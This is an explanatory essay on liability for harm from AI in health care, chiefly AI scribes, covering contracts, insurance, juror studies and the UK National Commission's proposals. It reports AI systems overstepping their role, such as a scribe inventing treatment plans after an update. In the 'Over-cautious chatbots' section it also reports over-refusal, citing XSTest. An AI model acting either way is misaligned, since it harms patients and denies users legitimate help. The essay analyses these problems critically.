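If the vendor owed the patient no legal duty, the equal split of fault has no legal effect. People might fairly say the vendor was half to blame, but the operator pays the whole sum unless its contract lets it recover money from the vendor.

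The last row shows liability for one's own share only, which many American states apply in some form. The operator pays its £250,000 and the patient does not recover the rest. The patient therefore bears the risk that the vendor cannot pay, which the operator would bear under joint and several liability. The operator chose the vendor and could have checked its finances, whereas the patient probably did not know the vendor's name.

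Some states compromise. In Texas, for example, a defendant is generally liable for the full sum only if it was more than 50% at fault. Other states divide whatever an insolvent party cannot pay among the remaining parties. Suppose the patient was 20% at fault because she ignored a pharmacist's question about her tablets, and the operator and the insolvent vendor were each 40% at fault. If the vendor's share were divided between the other two in proportion to their fault, the operator would pay about £333,000, compared with £400,000 under the English rule and £200,000 if it were liable only for its own share.

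### How jurors divide the fault

The percentages matter most in states with own-share liability, where a jury usually sets them. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how people divide fault when an AI system is involved. The researchers recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors. Each judged two of four invented cases, which concerned a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked novel and deleted business data.

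The participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the "deployer", the user and the AI system. The deployer in the study also developed the system, so it corresponds to a vendor. The user is an individual who typed a request, more like a GP than a surgery. Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks on both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person, and asked everyone to divide the fault again among the other three.

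Three participants gave the same first answer about the leaked novel, assigning 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, but their second answers differed.

| Second answer | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's whole share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Spread it in proportion to the other shares | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Moved fault away from the company | 25% | 30% | 45% |

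On damages of £500,000 under own-share liability, the company would owe £125,000 less on the third answer than on the first.

In 71 (73%) of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, at least some of the fault moved to the victim, the user or both. That count includes people who merely scaled up everyone's share. A stricter measure, which counts only increases beyond such scaling, gives 26 of 95 (27%). Nguyen and colleagues call this shift "blame leakage".

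In a third stage, the researchers explained how the percentages would affect compensation. They assigned two-thirds of the participants a rule with a sudden threshold, such as one that gives a victim nothing if she is at least 50% at fault. These participants changed their answers enough to cross the threshold in only 10 of 258 judgments, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had not learned of such a rule. One participant cut the victim's fault from 50% to 49% while giving much the same reasons as before. Pooling all the rules, the researchers estimated that knowing about a threshold made a result favourable to the victim 3.9 percentage points more likely, but the true effect could be close to zero.

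The study is a weak guide to a claim against a surgery. The participants all had degrees, worked alone and heard no lawyers or witnesses. They judged no hospitals or doctors. In the weight-loss case, the nearest to health care, the AI's diet was safe and carried a warning, and a friend's advice to fast caused the harm. Only 9.5% of judgments in that case assigned the AI any fault. In England, a judge would divide the loss and give reasons, which the parties could challenge on appeal. The finding is more worrying for an American patient, because any fault shifted from the vendor to her reduces her compensation, even under joint and several liability.

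### What contracts change

A contract between the operator and the vendor can change how they divide the loss without changing what the patient receives. The 1978 Act preserves express terms that limit or exclude contribution. If the vendor's terms exclude contribution completely, the operator bears all £500,000.

The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 stops a business from excluding its liability for injuries caused by its negligence, but the rule mainly protects the injured person. In *Thompson v T Lohan (Plant Hire)* (1987), a company hired out an excavator with a driver, whose carelessness killed a man. The Court of Appeal enforced a term that made the hirer bear the cost, because the man's widow could still recover in full from the excavator's owner. A surgery that signed a vendor's standard terms could still argue that a cap on the vendor's liability was unreasonable. It would have a better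 chance if it had no opportunity to negotiate and the vendor could easily have insured the risk.

An indemnity is a promise to reimburse someone for a loss, and it can apply whether or not the person giving it was at fault. This makes it the operator's best protection when the vendor owed the patient nothing. If the vendor has promised to cover any claim that arises from content the scribe invented, the vendor must pay the operator £500,000 even though the patient could not have sued the vendor. A vendor's terms might also require the surgery to reimburse the vendor whenever staff use the scribe outside its intended purpose or fail to review a draft. In the apixaban case, that term could make the surgery bear the whole loss instead of half.

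A contractual duty to report changes helps a surgery when a system exceeds its role after an update. Suppose the vendor promised 30 days' notice before changing the underlying model, then changed it overnight, and the new model began writing treatment plans. The surgery could sue for breach of contract without proving that the vendor was careless. It would have to show that notice would have made a difference, for instance because it tested every new version before letting doctors use it. Any cap on liability in the contract would probably apply to this claim too.

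The application developer has a similar problem with its own supplier. Suppose it owes the surgery £250,000, but the model developer's standard terms limit liability to a year's fees, or £20,000. Even if the model caused the whole problem, the application developer must pay the remaining £230,000 itself. It could seek a contribution only if the model developer had also been liable to the patient, which is doubtful for a general model, and the same contract may exclude contribution anyway. A small application developer may not have the money, which would leave the surgery with an insolvent vendor, as in the earlier case.

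In 2024 Mello advised American hospitals to use their contracts to make AI developers carry a fair share of liability. She thought hospitals could bargain hard because many vendors were eager to sell, often in exchange for patient data. Bargaining with the largest AI companies seems harder. Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, said in October 2026 that many health systems were in a "standoff" with those companies over who would control AI agents and be responsible for them (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). Hospitals fear that an agent could act outside their protected systems and expose patients' records. Anderson said that in most states the health care provider is currently liable. The report doesn't name the hospitals or AI companies in the dispute or give any contract terms, so it is hard to tell how far apart the two sides are.

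### Insurance and insolvent vendors

Doctronic, an American vendor, has offered to carry the risk itself. It runs a pilot in Utah in which an AI chatbot renews prescriptions, under an agreement that exempts it from some state rules. The company has bought a malpractice policy that explicitly covers the AI system, according to Medical Economics (2026). "Whether it's caused by the AI or not - we will take the risk," its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told IT Brief UK.

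The pilot covers 190 common medicines and excludes painkillers, drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and injections. Fortune (2026) reports that a doctor reviews the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine, after which the AI can act alone and doctors check a random 10%. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that in July doctors were still reviewing every renewal, and that 11 members of the state's medical licensing board had asked for the programme to stop. Doctronic says its system matches doctors' decisions 99.2% of the time, but that figure comes from treatment plans in 500 urgent care cases, not from prescription renewals.

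The policy makes Doctronic more likely to be able to pay a patient, but it does not make Doctronic liable to her. Liability insurance normally pays only when the company is legally responsible. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Mello says courts have not decided whether an AI company is responsible in the way a prescribing doctor would be, mostly because nobody has brought the question to them. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* suggests that the policy might influence how courts decide.

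Doctronic does not seem to have published the policy's limits or exclusions, which would matter most if the system exceeded its role. An insurer that agreed to cover renewals of 190 medicines might refuse to pay if the chatbot changed a dose or renewed an opioid, and the patient would then depend on Doctronic's own funds.

Other insurers have moved in the opposite direction. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026, including one that removes cover for bodily injury. General liability policies often exclude professional services already, so the change may affect a software company or a care home more than a doctor with malpractice insurance. With an explicit exclusion, buyers at least know that they need other cover. An exclusion in a private clinic's policy could leave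 the clinic unable to pay an injured patient. Under joint and several liability, the patient could then claim full compensation from the vendor, if the vendor was liable to her.

The vendor may be bankrupt by then. Character.AI, a companion chatbot company once worth more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of child users. In early December a buyer bid just over $32 million for its platform at auction, subject to court approval, and the company says the service will continue. In an American bankruptcy sale of this kind, the buyer usually takes the business free of most earlier claims. The chatbot can therefore keep operating under a new owner while the people it allegedly harmed compete with other creditors for the old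 company's remaining assets.

A surgery's scribe may come from a much smaller company than Character.AI, which did not sell clinical software. Requiring the scribe's vendor to hold insurance helps only if the cover lasts. Professional indemnity policies usually pay for claims made while the policy is in force, whenever the mistake happened. If the vendor closes and its policy lapses a year after the patient's stroke, no insurer will cover a claim made in the third year. The surgery should therefore also ask who will pay for cover after the vendor stops trading.

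## Who ought to bear responsibility

Under current English law, a state scheme would probably compensate the woman who had the stroke, her GP might have to justify her own signature to the GMC, and the vendor would contribute only if somebody proved a case against it. Some object that this is unfair to the GP, and others that it gives the vendor little reason to improve its scribe. The patient may not care about either objection, as long as she gets the money and an honest explanation. Much of the disagreement over who ought to be responsible comes from different views of what liability is for.

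### Staff as a liability sink

Doctors' organisations argue that responsibility should follow control and knowledge. Their argument has three premises:

1. People should be responsible for a harm in proportion to how far they could have foreseen and prevented it.
2. Staff have little say in how a company builds an AI system, and often cannot tell why it produced a particular output.
3. The vendor controls the design, and the operator controls the settings, the training and the workload.

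Much of the responsibility for a bad output belongs to the vendor and the operator. If the law places it all on clinicians, they become "liability sinks", held liable for failures that others were better placed to prevent.

Medical Protection, a member-owned organisation that helps doctors and dentists with claims and complaints, applies this argument to British law in *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026). In its invented example, a woman on warfarin, another blood thinner, has recently had diarrhoea and vomiting. An AI dosing tool wrongly recommends a higher dose, and her GP follows the advice. A week later she has a serious bleed and needs surgery and intensive care. Medical Protection fears that a court could hold the GP wholly liable, and thinks the tool's maker should be liable too.

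Critics could answer that the GP had the control that mattered. She did not need to understand the software to ask whether a patient who had just been ill should take more warfarin. The same answer could also apply to Medical Protection's other example, in which a radiologist, reassured because an AI tool has flagged nothing, misses an abnormality that a later review finds on the same X-ray.

A defender of the argument can reply that the first premise concerns how much responsibility each party bears. A GP with time to check the dose bears more responsibility than one with four patients waiting, but in both cases the company that sold a faulty dosing tool bears some. This reply is convincing, but it supports dividing the loss rather than exempting staff from it.

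For NHS staff, the phrase "liability sink" also exaggerates the financial risk, because the state schemes normally pay. Medical Protection accepts that taxpayers fund NHS claims, so clinicians in private practice who arrange their own cover have the most to lose financially. Medical Protection has an interest in the outcome because it helps its members with such claims. An NHS doctor may still spend years as the main witness in a claim and face a GMC investigation, and changing product liability law would not prevent either.

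The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' organisation in the United States, issued a brief that gives doctors, developers and health care organisations separate responsibilities (Vaidya, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, 2026). The AMA then called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended (Bettelheim, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, 2026). It also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations.

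The shield's scope would depend largely on what "as intended" means. A GP who asks an AI scribe for a diagnosis is not using it as intended, so the shield would not cover her. The GP in the apixaban case used the scribe to write a note, but the intended use includes checking the draft, so she might not be covered either. The shield would clearly protect a doctor who read the draft carefully and missed one altered digit. She would probably win a negligence case anyway, but the shield might spare her from having to defend one.

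A broader shield could leave patients with nobody to sue. Bettelheim describes an Alabama case about a patient who died after being screened by software for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. If the doctors had also been shielded, the family might have had no claim. Medical Protection's proposal avoids this problem because it gives the patient another party to sue without removing the first.

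### Why clinicians should still answer

Whether a treatment suits a patient often depends on facts the software doesn't have, such as how frail the patient looks or what they said last month. Someone who knows those facts should make the final decision and be able to justify it. The clinician is usually the only professional who can do this. In the apixaban case, only the GP knew that nobody had discussed the dose.

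The MHRA (2026) reported a strong consensus that AI should support professionals and not take full responsibility for clinical decisions. It was summarising evidence gathered by the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent group the MHRA set up in 2025 to advise on new rules.

The argument's weakness is that the clinician's decision may be a formality. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, from the University of Cambridge's AI programme ai@cam (2026), warns that someone can remain "nominally responsible" for a decision the system has in practice already made. The clinician may also not know the patient well. The colleague who changed the apixaban prescription relied on the note, and a doctor who reads an AI summary instead of the full record knows only what the software included.

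ai@cam would respond by protecting human judgement through workplace policies, requirements for evidence and limits on what AI systems can do. A 2025 white paper that Medical Protection supported goes further and recommends that, until product liability law changes, AI tools give clinicians information instead of recommendations. That could work for software designed to advise. It would not have prevented the apixaban error, because the scribe was already supposed to record information and nothing more.

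This argument establishes less about compensation than it may seem to, because a clinician can owe her patient and the GMC an explanation without having to pay for a vendor's mistake. Someone can therefore believe both that GPs should answer for what they sign and that vendors should pay for much of the harm.

### Making the operator pay first

One argument is that the operator, such as a surgery using an AI scribe, should pay first because it is best able to organise payment, even if it is not the most to blame. A patient usually knows which surgery treated her but not which companies wrote its software. If the surgery has to pay first, she can claim from it without waiting for several companies to argue over their shares. The surgery also chose the scribe, can spread the cost of a rare injury through insurance or a state scheme, and can use its contract to recover money from the vendor.

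The AMA supports a narrower version, in which hospitals, insurers and others are responsible if they require doctors to use a particular AI product and it causes harm. This fits the principle that whoever has control should bear responsibility, because a doctor who has to use a particular AI scribe cannot protect her patients by choosing a better one. This rule would matter less in British general practice, where many GPs choose a scribe because a colleague recommended it.

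The argument depends on the operator being able to recover compensation from the vendor, but many operators have little power to negotiate good terms. Medical Protection told Ireland's health care regulator that AI companies sometimes limit or exclude responsibility for how their systems perform, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Liability 'gap' in AI health guidance* (2026). A surgery that has to accept such a term may pay compensation and be unable to recover it from the vendor. Public money would then cover the vendor's mistakes, and the vendor would have less reason to correct them.

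Operators could negotiate with suppliers collectively. NHS England already publishes a list of AI scribe suppliers, and it could require each one to carry insurance and accept liability for fabricated content its product generates. A small home-care agency has no equivalent body to negotiate for it, and its insurance may not cover AI at all. Requiring the operator to pay first is therefore reasonable in the NHS, but in social care it could bankrupt the operator and leave the injured person uncompensated.

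### Making the vendor pay without fault

The case for making vendors pay without proof of carelessness is particularly strong when a system exceeds its role. The vendor of an AI scribe decides whether to include a "Plan" heading, what the standing instructions prohibit and whether a filter checks the draft. An improvement to the product protects the patients of every doctor who uses it, not just those of one vigilant GP. An injured patient cannot see how the vendor made these decisions, so a careless vendor may escape liability if she has to prove carelessness. The vendor can also recover the cost of injuries that still occur by charging all its customers slightly more.

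Medical Protection wants legislation to classify AI systems as products subject to strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault. It expects that doctors would be more willing to use AI, vendors would design safer systems, responsibility would be shared more fairly, and the NHS and private clinicians would pay less for defects that others caused. To support the safety claim, it says that matching responsibility to control has raised standards in medicines, aviation and medical devices. But those industries also face demanding checks before their products reach the public, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from liability.

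Vendors can object that no company can always keep its product within its intended role, because a language model can respond to almost any request. Under strict liability, a vendor might have to pay damages even when a GP deliberately asked its note-taking tool for a diagnosis. The cost could drive small companies out of the market, and patients whose doctors used these companies' products well would lose the benefit.

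However, strict product liability would not make vendors pay for every injury. The patient would still have to prove a defect and causation, and the vendor could claim a contribution from a careless GP practice. A court could also distinguish treatment that the scribe added unprompted from treatment that the GP asked it for. Vendors can do a great deal to prevent unprompted additions, for example by removing the "Plan" heading, but preventing requested ones depends partly on the GP. The case for vendor liability is weaker still for a misheard digit, because recording doses is part of the scribe's intended role and no vendor can eliminate every mishearing.

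### Paying patients from a fund

A stroke harms a patient just as much whether her GP, the AI vendor or nobody was at fault. A trial over fault is slow and expensive, and she may receive nothing. A public fund could instead compensate her once she shows that an AI error caused her injury, and leave blame to regulators.

Such schemes already exist for other injuries. New Zealand's general accident compensation scheme, which began in 1974, covers many injuries caused by medical treatment, and patients give up the right to sue for compensation for those injuries. The United Kingdom makes a fixed payment to people severely disabled by a vaccine, whether or not anyone was careless.

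One objection is that vendors might take less care if the fund paid for their mistakes. The fund could reduce this risk by charging each vendor a levy based on the harm its products had caused, or by recovering its payments from careless vendors. Both would bring back some of the disputes the fund is meant to avoid, but patients would already have their money while the fund and the vendor argued.

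Deciding whom to include is harder. A fund only for AI injuries would compensate a patient whose AI scribe invented a dose but not one whose medical secretary typed the same dose by mistake. A fund for all treatment injuries would be fairer but much more expensive, because it would pay many people who now receive nothing. It would also have to decide whether the low dose caused the stroke. The 84-year-old who lost his evening visits after a scribe recommended a cut in support would get nothing from either fund unless he was injured as a result.

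### Whether there is a responsibility gap

A fund is most attractive when nobody has done anything wrong, and some philosophers think AI will often cause harm in this way. In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) argued that we normally hold people responsible for a machine because they can control and predict what it does. If a machine learns behaviour that its makers cannot predict, they lose that control, and it would be unjust to blame them for the result. The machine cannot deserve blame either, so there is a responsibility gap, in which nobody meets the conditions of blame for the harm.

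The two conditions for responsibility are control and foresight. A person has control if she could have prevented the harm or made it less likely. She has foresight if she knew or should have known of the danger. A GP who sees a dose that the AI invented and doesn't correct it meets both conditions. A patient who takes the tablets as labelled has some control but lacks foresight, because she has no reason to suspect the dose.

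We can test Matthias's claim on the earlier case in which the vendor, the surgery and the GP are all careful, but one altered digit in a drug list gets through and the patient has a stroke. We also assume that the model developer has warned its customers that the model invents material, and that the surgery gives its doctors enough time to check their notes and compares a sample of them with the recordings.

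Nobody foresaw this particular error, but the developer, the vendor, the surgery and the GP all knew that a few errors would get through. They also had some control, because the vendor could have withdrawn the product and the GP could have typed her own notes. It was reasonable to accept a small risk in return for the scribe's benefits, so nobody deserves blame. Doctors accept similar risks when they prescribe drugs that occasionally cause severe side effects, and few people would call each side effect a responsibility gap.

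This scribe does not learn from its consultations, so Matthias could object that it is an easy case. A system that continually changed its own behaviour would be harder to predict, but a company that releases one into a surgery knows that it is unpredictable, and can be blamed for releasing it if the risk was unreasonable. The responsibility gap reappears only if releasing the system was reasonable, and then the harm again results from a risk that people were entitled to take.

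People may still feel that somebody ought to answer for the altered digit, since they would blame a person who had changed it. Even if neither was at fault, the vendor and the surgery can partly meet that demand by explaining what happened, apologising and trying to stop it happening again. The patient took most of the physical risk while the vendor earned money and the surgery saved time, so it also seems fair for one of them to compensate her, or for both to do so through a fund.

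A more troubling gap can open when no single organisation has all the relevant knowledge. Suppose the vendor knows that last night's update made the scribe write more freely, and the surgery knows that two doctors have found odd treatment plans this week. Either fact alone might not justify switching the scribe off, but together they would. Something similar may have happened with Tessa, the eating disorders chatbot, if the charity never knew about the upgrade. Because this gap comes from how organisations share information, requiring vendors to announce changes and operators to report strange outputs could close much of it. These duties would also make it clear who was to blame if either party withheld what it knew.

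### How liability changes behaviour

Economists usually judge a liability rule by the precautions it encourages. Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) set out the standard model, in which each party compares the cost of a precaution with the damages it expects to pay. Suppose one note in a million causes a £500,000 injury, so the expected harm from each note is 50p. Suppose also that a filter costs the vendor 10p a note and prevents nine in ten of these injuries.

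If every injured patient can prove that leaving out the filter was careless, the vendor will install it under either negligence or strict liability, because it costs 10p a note and the expected harm without it is 50p. The filter reduces that harm to 5p. Under negligence, patients bear the 5p because the vendor has taken reasonable care. Under strict liability, the vendor bears it and will probably raise the price, so a surgery that gains almost nothing from the scribe may stop using it. Shavell argues that strict liability can discourage excessive use of a risky product as well as carelessness in making it.

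The two rules differ more when carelessness is hard to prove. If only 15% of injured patients could prove it, a vendor that left out the filter would expect to pay 7.5p a note in damages. The filter costs 10p a note, so a vendor interested only in profit would leave it out. Strict liability would correct this if patients found it much easier to prove that the scribe was defective than that the vendor was careless. It would achieve little if they still could not prove what had caused their injuries.

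The model also depends on parties bearing the cost of their own mistakes, which they often don't in the NHS. Hospital trusts pay into their indemnity scheme partly according to their claims records, but GP practices pay no separate premium for theirs. Making practices pay first would therefore compensate patients without giving partners much financial reason to check their AI scribes. The CQC and the GMC probably influence partners more than liability would.

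#### Defensive medicine

Fear of liability can also make doctors too cautious. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied American military hospitals, where active-duty patients could not sue over negligent treatment. This immunity reduced inpatient spending by about 5%, with no measurable harm to the patients. Some of the care that doctors gave other patients therefore seems to have protected the doctors more than it helped the patients. The effect may be smaller in England, where NHS doctors do not normally pay damages themselves, but they still want to avoid complaints and investigations.

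AI could make defensive medicine worse, because every suggestion a doctor rejects may later become evidence against her. If an AI scribe adds "consider blood test" to 20 notes a day, the GP may find it safest to order all 20 tests. Patients would then have needless procedures because of suggestions that nobody authorised the scribe to make.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested how potential jurors might judge doctors who accept or reject AI advice. In the study, 2,000 American adults each read one of four scenarios in which an AI system recommended standard or non-standard treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting a recommendation of standard treatment than for rejecting it. Doctors who rejected a non-standard recommendation and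 gave standard care gained no similar protection. A doctor who knew this might feel less safe ignoring a non-standard recommendation, though written scenarios are a limited guide to what a jury would decide after hearing experts.

Uncertainty about the law may also discourage doctors from using AI at all. According to the minutes of the National AI Commission's second meeting, its members agreed unclear liability was a significant barrier to adoption. This supports Medical Protection's prediction that clearer law would increase use. But AI scribes have spread quickly despite the uncertainty, so the effect may be greater for tools that recommend treatment.

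#### Over-cautious chatbots

Vendors can practise a kind of defensive medicine by making a system refuse too much. A patient can quote a harmful answer in court, but she would find it harder to prove that a chatbot's refusal to help injured her. A vendor that fears claims might therefore block every question about symptoms.

Language models can be too cautious. For *XSTest*, Röttger and colleagues (2024) wrote 250 harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a computer program. One version of Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them. The experiment used older models and did not test whether lawsuits cause over-caution. Competition may push vendors to be less cautious, since by 2025 chatbots had nearly stopped adding medical warnings to their answers.

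A booking assistant should usually refuse to give medical advice, but refusing can be dangerous if it does nothing else. If a patient types that her chest hurts and the assistant replies only that it cannot discuss symptoms, it has kept to its role but may have delayed care she urgently needed. Under a sensible rule, liability would therefore depend on whether the vendor and the surgery had arranged for urgent messages to reach a person, as well as on whether the assistant gave advice.

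### What the National Commission recommended

In a call for evidence that ran from December 2025 to February 2026, the National Commission asked whether the current legal framework for establishing liability was sufficient, had gaps or was unfit for AI. The MHRA counted 761 responses to the whole call, about two-thirds of them from individuals. Of patients and members of the public, 75% said the framework was unfit, compared with 50% of health professionals and 49% of health care providers. In contrast, 62% of industry respondents thought existing law worked in most cases but left gaps, and 14% thought it was sufficient.

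These groups have different interests. Patients may find it hard to bring a claim, while companies benefit from a law that makes them difficult to sue. The respondents also chose to take part, so the percentages do not measure national opinion.

The MHRA also asked who should be liable when care involving AI goes badly. Some respondents chose the professional who used the system, others the provider that deployed it and others the manufacturer. The MHRA did not publish how many took each view, but it found broad agreement that responsibility should not rest with one person or institution, and many respondents wanted more clarity. The question offered two scenarios, in which a professional wrongly overrides a correct answer or follows an incorrect one. Neither covered a system that gives advice nobody wanted from it.

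The Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026 after hearing from more than 12,000 people, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). It proposes a "shared-responsibility model", in which manufacturers, health care providers, professionals and regulators each have distinct duties. Sales contracts between manufacturers and providers should set out both parties' risk controls and regulatory commitments. The Commission hopes this will keep frontline staff from bearing "the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities", as quoted in HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

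Shared responsibility helps only if each duty is assigned to one party. A contract that makes the surgery and the vendor jointly responsible for "monitoring performance" would let each assume that the other was comparing notes with recordings. It would be better to require the surgery to check 50 notes a month and the vendor to investigate any invented treatment within a week. Such a contract would also make it easier to prove who had failed, although it would not stop a powerful vendor from capping its liability.

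The Commission recommends that the Department of Health and Social Care bring together health care organisations from across the UK to make sure patients have redress if their care "falls below what is reasonably expected", according to HTN. That wording resembles the test for negligence. It would cover the patient whose GP skimmed the note, but perhaps not one harmed after everybody had taken reasonable care, so the Commission is not proposing a no-fault fund.

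The Commission also wants the MHRA to authorise new AI models in stages, which it compares to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. A model would first work under close supervision and tight limits, and would gain fuller authorisation after performing safely. Supervisors could look during the first stage for departures from its intended role that laboratory tests had missed. The Commission also recommends continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, including fines. These proposals mainly concern medical devices, so an ordinary AI scribe might fall outside them unless the definition of a device changes. HTN reports that the Commission wants that definition updated.

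In Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*, Sarah Townley of Medical Protection welcomed the Commission's recognition that clinicians could become a liability sink, but was disappointed that it made no specific recommendation to update product liability law. That work remains with the Law Commission. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates risks to patients without assigning blame or liability, supports shared responsibility. It has also begun an investigation into AI scribes in hospitals, according to its *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026).

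The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). On staged authorisation, it has so far promised only to explore new routes. The MHRA has committed to issuing draft guidance by December 2026 on how makers should manage changes to AI devices, which could help with updates that add functions overnight. It will consult in 2027 on which AI products count as devices and how to classify them. The government plans to publish a timetable for all 44 and name who is responsible for each by spring 2027, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026).
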